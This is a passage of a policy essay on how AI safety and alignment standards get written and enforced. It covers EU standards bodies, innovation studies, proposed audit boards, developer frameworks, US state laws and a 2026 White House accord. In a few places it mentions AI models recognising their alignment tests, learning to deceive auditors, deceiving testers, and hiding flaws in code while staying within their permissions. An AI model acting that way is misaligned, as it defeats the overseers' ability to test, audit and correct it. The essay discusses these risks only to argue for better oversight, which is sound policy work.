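The Commission also argued that industry's role was bound to be central, because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the standards. Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund this work through grants to the four officially recognised interest groups, which total about €4.2 million a year for standards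 on every subject.

Secrecy matters more because harmonised standards form part of EU law. For that reason, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the disclosure of finished ones. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's president, points out that the court did not decide whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission thinks it does not, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists the finished standard. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has already made many of its choices.

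The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviewed their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the request on 27 November.

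Her decision does not establish that large companies have shaped the AI standards in their favour, but outsiders would struggle to find out if they had.

Faster procedures could make this even harder. When CEN and CENELEC dropped the usual final vote on the most delayed AI drafts, they removed one opportunity to object. ANEC, which represents consumers, insists in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (CEN-CENELEC) that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It wants the Commission to set up a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess harmonised standards. The Commission's October 2026 proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, according to OpenForum Europe.

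### Do early standards hold back innovation?

The evidence is mixed on whether early standards also slow the search for something better, though critics often assume they do. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) uses the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which asks companies about their new products and processes. It estimates how formal standards and regulation affect innovation efficiency, roughly what a company gets for its spending on innovation, at different levels of market uncertainty.

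| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

Standards appear to help in unsettled markets and hinder in settled ones, which is close to the opposite of what the critics would predict. Blind and colleagues explain the difference by regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and information asymmetry, in which one side knows much more than the other. A government that regulates an uncertain market may know too little to choose sensible rules, whereas the companies on a standards committee know more. In a settled market, those companies have had time to learn which rules would keep competitors out.

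But the result is a poor guide to alignment. Companies can be unsure what customers will buy even when they know exactly how to make a product safe. Innovation efficiency also leaves out harm to other people, so a rule that stopped a dangerous product could be worthwhile even if it lowered efficiency. A survey of companies cannot easily separate the effect of standards from the effects of other differences between markets.

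The Innovation Research Caucus's *Standards and Innovation* (2025), a review of empirical studies, concludes that standards promote gradual improvement in mature industries but may restrict radical innovation in volatile ones. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* suggests that findings on standards and innovation may conflict because researchers rarely specify the stage of a technology's life they are studying. It found frequent warnings about standardising too early or too late, but no systematic study of how the timing affects innovation.

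If Blind and colleagues are right, a government-mandated standard might be the worst arrangement for a young field. The OSI purchasing rules fit that description, although they failed partly because buyers could easily get round them.

### Expiry dates and other remedies

A committee could limit the damage from a bad standard by giving it an expiry date. The six years that ISO has traditionally allowed its provisional specifications would be far too long for an alignment test, and one year would be more sensible. But if a law relies on the standard and the committee has nothing to replace it with, companies will ask legislators to postpone their duties, which EU legislators did in 2026. Letting the certificate expire but keeping the duty to test would be safer, because a company could no longer claim safety based on an obsolete method but would still have to look for problems.

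Scheduled revision is gentler, but it can be too slow. British rules of 1894 set the number of lifeboats by a ship's size, on a scale that stopped at 10,000 tons. In 1912 the *Titanic*, at more than 46,000 tons, carried more lifeboats than the rules required, but they had room for only about half the people aboard. AI models could likewise outgrow a standard's scale of dangerous capabilities. The standard could require a revision as soon as any model reached the top level, even if none was scheduled.

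Numbered versions let careful companies move to a better method without waiting for everyone else, but they also let other companies keep using the old one. In 2014 researchers showed that an attacker could force many secure web connections to use an encryption protocol from 1996, because browsers and websites still supported it for compatibility. The IETF prohibited that protocol the following year. Each old version therefore needs a date after which nobody may use it, and that date should come sooner than it did for WEP, which the card industry banned nine years after researchers broke it.

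Committees can reduce false assurance by stating how much safety a standard provides. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 1, the lowest, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires less than one per 100 million hours. An engineer who buys a level 1 device therefore knows that it isn't reliable enough to protect a whole city.

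Nobody can put such a number on alignment yet. A certificate could still state plainly that the developer ran certain tests, that the model may have recognised some of them, and that the results do not establish how it behaves outside testing. An honest label like this should reduce the extra use that the certificate encourages (*k* in the earlier formula). This works only if customers read it, so the label should probably appear wherever the company advertises its certificate.

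### The danger of waiting

If nobody writes a standard, companies still develop habits, and a later committee may make those habits the standard. American limits on chemicals in workplace air are an example. A private association of industrial hygienists had published recommended limits for decades, and in 1971 the Labor Department turned several hundred of them into law. In 1990 S. A. Roach and S. M. Rappaport compared the association's limits with the studies of workers it had cited. The limits had little relation to how many workers fell ill but closely matched the amounts already in the air of the workplaces studied. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many of the limits were based on what people thought industry could achieve.

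The department tried to tighten or add hundreds of limits in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out the changes in 1992, and most of the limits from 1971 still apply. These standards fixed a poor practice in place at least as firmly as an early standard might have, even though they were not hasty.

AI developers already release models that recognise some of their alignment tests. If they continue for five more years without a serious accident, a committee looking for best practice may treat this as normal. Companies will sit on that committee, and by then they will have customers, contracts and release schedules that depend on the practice.

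The risks of moving early and of waiting therefore depend on the requirement. If a committee makes developers publish how they ran their tests and this proves useless, the companies lose some staff time and the committee can delete the rule in the next edition. If it wrongly certifies a model as aligned, people may give that model control that they cannot easily take back.

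## Who should write the rules while the practices are still forming

AI companies release new models every few months, whether or not standards bodies have finished writing the safety rules. If they haven't, someone else writes the rules, usually the developer's own staff. Who writes them matters most when there is no agreed test, because the writer then also decides what counts as passing.

### Leaving the frontier to faster institutions

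Roberts and Ziosi advise the traditional standards bodies to avoid the newest technical questions. They interviewed 50 people, including people who write AI standards, people who use them and staff of rival organisations. They wanted outsiders because insiders have an interest in the answer. One interviewee joked that some people who write standards see ISO as the solution to every problem.

The interviews revealed four problems, the most basic being that few companies use the standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001. Industry groups and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose, and companies told to choose among them feel overwhelmed. A certificate for a language model may also lose its value soon after a company gets it, because the model keeps changing.

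Standards bodies also struggle with value judgments. They expect people to argue on technical grounds, which works for setting the size of a shipping container but not for defining fairness. A common American test treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. An interviewee said that deploying a system built to that rule would be illegal in Britain.

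Forty-five countries take part in SC 42, the international AI committee, and 25 more observe, but participation is uneven. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable with the work. Another compared well-paid company specialists, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some large companies place people on several national committees and so influence more than one country's vote. Efforts to include more outsiders also disrupted the work, because many could not attend regularly and new arrivals reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

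The last problem is speed, since ISO projects took 18, 24 or 36 months when Roberts and Ziosi did their research. Researchers already knew several ways to reduce bias in software that sorts people into groups, but experts agreed much less about what would make text fair when a language model writes it for thousands of purposes.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. One was for new organisations to replace ISO and IEC, as the IETF did for internet protocols. But those were network standards, whereas AI companies can sell a model without any common safety rule. Etienne Chaponniere, who runs technical standards at the chip company Qualcomm, said on a panel in February 2026 that in telecoms "you cannot ship a product unless you comply to a standard", whereas AI safety standards tend to come after the products (transcript in Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026). A new body would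 therefore need pressure from governments and certifiers to get its standards adopted, and ISO and IEC already have ties to both.

Alternatively, ISO and IEC could make more use of their quicker procedures. Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken scrutiny, make it easier for companies to capture the process, and still be slower than an industry group.

Roberts and Ziosi prefer a division of labour. The formal bodies would handle well-understood, "trailing-edge" matters, mostly through general standards for how an organisation should work, and faster institutions would write the detailed technical specifications. For example, ISO might require developers to test for bias before release, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, would supply the test and replace it when it went out of date. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committees. Roberts and Ziosi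 found weaker links between the formal bodies and the government AI safety institutes, which develop many of the tests.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could work on standards together. The first is the mostly Western and allied governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. They have plenty of expertise and could move quickly, so they might agree on safety thresholds, but other countries would have little reason to accept the result. A group that included both the United States and China would be slower but better suited to building trust, perhaps through common plans for responding to incidents. A worldwide group like SC 42 would have the most legitimacy but be the slowest.

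### From bias to alignment

Roberts and Ziosi chose bias partly because it is a relatively mature subject in AI policy, and they don't claim it represents every AI problem. Some of their findings should still apply to alignment. ISO projects are slow whatever their subject, and a test that models learn to recognise goes out of date at least as fast as a bias benchmark. Company specialists would probably dominate standards work on alignment even more than on bias, since few outsiders can examine a frontier model closely.

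Disagreement over values might be less of an obstacle. Countries define unlawful discrimination differently, but hardly any government wants a model that secretly works against the people overseeing it. Governments would find it much harder to agree on whom a model should obey when its developer, its user and the state want different things.

This division of labour transfers badly to safety practices that are still undeveloped. ISO can say "test for bias" and leave the details to MLCommons because MLCommons knows how to build such a test, even if people argue about it. If ISO said "test for alignment", no institution could supply an adequate test, not even a safety institute that can revise a document in weeks, because nobody has invented a method for it.

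Speed would still be useful when a test fails. If researchers found that models had learned to recognise an alignment test, an institute could withdraw it the same week, while a formal committee would need months to amend its standard. The advice is sound for maintaining existing tests, but it works more broadly only if leading-edge problems become trailing-edge ones in time for a committee to deal with them. Although people can wait for better bias standards, with real harm to those whom biased systems treat unfairly, they may not be able to wait for alignment standards if the first serious failure is also the worst.

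### A body built in advance

In 2022, O’Keefe and colleagues worried about this delay. They suspected that the existing bodies would not cope with AI powerful enough to transform society, and wanted someone to investigate whether this was true. If so, they thought people should design a new body and start building it before there was any alignment method to standardise.

Their ideal body would focus on that kind of AI, publish its standards free of charge and be able to start or revise one very quickly. It would state how much each standard, properly applied, reduced the worst risks. It would also write rules for organisations as well as systems, so that no company could conclude its system was safe merely because it had completed a checklist. For credibility, it would seek accreditation from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which oversees the private standards system in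 the United States.

Some of these aims conflict. ANSI expects an accredited body to hear all affected interests, balance them and consider appeals, and these procedures are much of the reason committees are slow. O'Keefe and colleagues shared the concern that such procedures could cause distraction and delay, but hoped a new body could apply them faster. No one could honestly estimate how far an alignment standard would reduce the worst risks. A body required to publish that estimate would at least have to admit that it didn't know, whereas most certificates include no such admission.

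A dedicated body could also give rivals a legally safer place to talk. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American law gives genuine standards work special protection. In his reply, Cihon suggested that an existing organisation, the Joint Development Foundation, might fill this role. He also wanted a recurring survey of experts on which practices were mature enough to standardise. The 2023 survey of 51 specialists was similar, but it covered whether companies should follow a practice, not whether the practice was ready.

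### A standing board for auditors

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) also want a new institution, but they think issuing fixed audit standards in the meantime is "actively harmful". Several organisations publish inconsistent documents, nobody has the job of withdrawing the old ones, and companies can ignore them all. Products also change faster than the documents. Within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had replaced the model behind it and added the ability to interpret and create images, so an audit designed for the original would have missed most of what the product could do.

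Manheim and colleagues use accounting as one of their precedents. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes American accounting rules and issues guidance when it is unclear how to treat a new kind of transaction. An AI board would similarly maintain principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and interpret them for auditors as cases arose. The auditors would examine the company as well as the model, including whether staff could report dangers and who could stop a training run. They could work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, provided the agreements were public, so that readers knew what the auditors could not disclose.

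They also insist that a company must be able to fail an audit. Developers often find a fault during testing, correct it and describe only the corrected model. Manheim and colleagues compare this with a company that lies to its accountants. Correcting the false figure doesn't make the others trustworthy, so the auditor should report the original fault even if the developer has fixed it. Otherwise the audit becomes one more stage of product development. Worse, they warn, a company that repeatedly tests a model against simple audits may end up training it to deceive auditors.

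However, the comparison with accounting makes AI safety look more developed than it is. An accountant can check a company's books against its bank statements, and everyone agrees on what it means for debts to exceed assets. An AI board would have no agreed definition of alignment to interpret. The securities regulator also requires publicly traded American companies to follow the accounting board's rules. Without similar backing, an AI board would add another document to the many that Manheim and colleagues complain about.

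### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey, and his colleagues ask how detailed a legal requirement should be while the practice is immature. They describe a scale from principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. A rule gives companies certainty and makes violations easy to prove, but it can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle lasts longer but is harder to enforce because companies can dispute what it means.

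Schuett and his co-authors consider nine safety practices, including evaluations and red-teaming, protection of model weights, and labels for AI-generated material. For each, they ask how specific the requirement could sensibly be, and then who should specify it. The answers can differ between practices. A legislator might reasonably set detailed rules for storing passwords now, since security engineers have decades of experience with it, but say only that a developer must keep its model under control.

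They advise governments to begin with principles, supervise closely how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. This approach lets a law take effect before best practices exist, and it doesn't require a new standards body.

This approach depends heavily on supervision. If a government adopts principles but nobody at the regulator has the expertise to challenge a developer's account of why its model is safe, the developer can interpret the principles however it likes, and the law amounts to self-regulation. Schuett and his co-authors also assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. That is probably true of the technical work, but developers also lose time and money if the improved practices are strict.

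### Private standards as a second best

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that private bodies should lead and governments should stay in the background. It accepts that private standards are imperfect but warns against the "nirvana" fallacy, the economist Harold Demsetz's term for rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. It compares private standards with regulation as it works in practice.

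Their evidence against regulation is mainly about its slowness. European officials drafted the AI Act for single-purpose systems and had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing power. Several commentators said the bill's threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

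Mueller and Yoo think people close to the technology would notice such changes sooner. They find it hard to imagine developers "being caught off guard" by advances they made themselves. Developers do know more about their models than regulators do, but they have still been surprised by what the models can do. In early 2023 an outside programmer released AutoGPT, which used OpenAI's models to pursue multi-step tasks. According to Manheim and colleagues, OpenAI's own evaluations had not suggested this use in advance.

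The defence of private standards doesn't apply to every body that writes them. Mueller and Yoo criticise ISO and IEC because independent experts and campaigners can take part only through national members and the finished documents are expensive. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs. They also warn that a premature standard can give "only the illusion of safety".

Mueller and Yoo would rather design better procedures. Under the usual meaning of consensus, a committee could in theory overrule civil society groups that made up 15% of its participants, as long as nearly everyone else agreed and had tried to resolve the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each stakeholder group. This would protect the civil society groups, but it would give companies a veto over every safety requirement they disliked.

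Governments would remain ready to regulate if companies refused to cooperate. That threat would work only if officials could carry it out, which would require people who understand frontier models. So a government that leaves writing the rules to private bodies needs much the same expertise as one that supervises developers directly.

### Developers' own rules

Several governments have acted since 2025 without settling this argument. Most of them start from frontier safety frameworks, which developers write for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

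A framework can commit a company to more than the law requires, but the company can change the framework. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and explain why it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that explanation was good enough.

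The table compares what governments have built on top of these frameworks, along with NIST's early drafts.

| Arrangement | Who writes the details | Who decides whether they are adequate | What an outsider can check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts wrote the commitments, and each developer writes a framework to meet them | The developer at first, then the European Commission's AI Office | The code and the developer's framework |
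| California's SB 53 | Each developer | The developer, though the state can punish broken promises | The developer's framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Each developer | The developer, with a state office to oversee it | The developer's framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Each developer | The developer, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Mainly the developer's framework |
| NIST's zero drafts | NIST, after public comment | The standards body that takes up the draft | Nothing until a standard is finished |
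| White House accord | Each company | The company, with a committee of its board | The company's own minimum standards |

### The EU's code of practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose models, and about a thousand participants commented. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign up must consider four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

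Because the science was unsettled, the experts wrote a duty that changes as the science advances. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. This is more demanding than the usual approach of standards bodies, which normally ask for what most competent companies already do. A company may use a different method from the one in the code if it can show that the result is at least as safe. It must reassess its framework at least once a year.

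For each risk, the company defines unacceptable levels, allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and holds the model back or adds protections if the risk is too high. In most cases it must also use independent evaluators. This is a working example of a requirement that doesn't need a known solution. But the company chooses the levels and the margin, so two signatories could accept quite different chances of losing control of a model.

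The AI Office can then disagree with them. It receives each company's framework and a report on each model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the underlying law. An evaluator can check whether a company followed the code's steps, but the AI Office has to judge whether the company's best efforts on loss of control were good enough, and it has no accepted test of alignment either.

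According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. Developers may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

Developers might prefer the presumption, but withholding it lets the AI Office ask for more as soon as researchers discover a weakness. That is a good reason to withhold it for loss of control, where nobody knows whether the written methods work.

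The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act still applies to both companies, but they gave up a convenient way to show compliance with the duties covered by the chapters they declined.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections they apply and how they use outside assessors.

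The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. The law doesn't name a standard or require the company to follow one. But if a good standard appeared next year, every large developer would have to explain publicly what it was doing about it. The requirement is a simple way to leave room for standards that nobody has written yet.

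The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise binding but also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework with vague thresholds is hard to violate, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

New York almost chose a stricter test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided what was unreasonable, much as Learned Hand decided that a careful tug owner would have bought radios. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that rule and brought the law close to California's. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with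 15 days for most incidents in California. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

Without the reasonableness test, New York will find it easier to punish a company for breaking its own framework than for having a poor one. Under the rejected version, developers could not have known in advance which releases were lawful, because judges have no accepted measure of alignment. But that version would have let someone other than the developer decide that the precautions were inadequate.

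Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and should catch a company that ran fewer tests than it promised or released a model without the required approval. California and New York might learn about such failures only from an employee who speaks out.

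This kind of audit is weaker at judging whether the promises were any good. Suppose one developer's framework stops a release if a model deceives its testers once, and another's allows ten such cases. Both developers could follow their own rules and get clean reports. Auditors would need a common standard to say that one was too lenient. If work on that standard started when the law was signed in July 2026 and took ISO's full 36 months, it would be finished in mid-2029, after the first audits.

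### NIST's drafts before the drafts

The US standards agency NIST is trying to shorten the wait for AI standards. In 2025 it started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with public comments and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. Early topics included how to document data and models and how to test AI systems.

Someone with five hours a week can comment on a zero draft without first learning how ISO works. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that standards bodies build zero drafts further into their own procedures. Some of the civil society participants they interviewed were sceptical of such schemes and thought only full participation would give them real influence. Their scepticism is reasonable, because the committee that receives the draft can change any of it after people have commented. The project also speeds up only the writing. The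 committee still has to vote, and until it finishes, auditors have no standard to certify against.

In its 2024 plan for AI standards, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* summarises it, NIST put terminology, testing practices and incident response plans among the urgent topics that committees could start on. It put techniques for explaining a model's behaviour among those that needed more basic research. NIST warned that a standard written ahead of the science might be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

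Companies that once ignored the committees are now paying attention. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from standards work, but by February 2026 it had an AI standards lead, who spoke on the same panel as Qualcomm's Chaponniere. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told the audience that regulators had "made reference to standards that do not yet exist". She said her company had invested little in the subject before but now gave it the utmost priority because it needed standards to comply. According to the Digital Watch transcript, Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, thought the best practices of the past few years should start to "graduate" into formal standards.

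A law that refers to an unwritten standard can at least get the right engineers to help write the standard. But they also bring their employers' interests, when the first draft is easiest to influence.

### The White House accord

The newest arrangement relies almost entirely on companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to monitor risks, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead,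 project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord originally had no deadlines. The administration and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
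| 31 January 2027 | Finish its own minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping its promises |

Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. These are minimum standards only in that each company sets its own minimum, so a strict company and a lenient one could both meet the January deadline.

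The subject of the standards is more ambitious. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Six companies have therefore promised to have minimum standards by the end of January for controls that no standards body knows how to certify.

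Standards bodies can probably mandate practices that are still undeveloped if they narrow what those practices must cover. For example, a company can record which systems a model enters and compare them with the ones it had permission to use. That would be a valuable control, and an auditor could test it by giving the model chances to exceed its permissions. It would do little to detect a model that stayed within its permissions while hiding a flaw in the code it was writing.

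Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could assess controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but accounting history supports her. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect auditors.

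Arthur Andersen had detailed accounting rules to check against and decades of experience, and it still approved misleading accounts. An AI auditor in January 2027 will have its client's new internal standards and its own methods. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods, submit to independent review and make clear in each report what they left out. A standards body could write most of these requirements now, because they concern the auditor's conduct rather than the model's.

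Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If the White House made the text binding as it stands, companies would be legally required to meet standards they had written themselves, as they already are in California. The change would be larger if a public body could reject a standard that was too weak.

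### When the auditor has nothing to check against

Financial auditors who can't obtain enough evidence to judge a company's accounts may issue a "disclaimer of opinion", a formal statement that they have reached no conclusion. Investors treat it as a serious warning, and lenders may refuse to deal with the company.

AI auditors could use the same approach for alignment. A report might confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework and kept its model inside the sandbox, but decline to give an opinion on whether the model shared its developer's goals. This would be more honest than a clean certificate. It would also fit the advice of Manheim and colleagues that an audit should establish the facts and leave regulators and lawmakers to decide what to require.

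Under the accord, a company could receive such a disclaimer and release the model the same day. An auditor can tell the public that nobody knows whether a model is aligned, but only a government can prohibit a company from releasing it until that is known.
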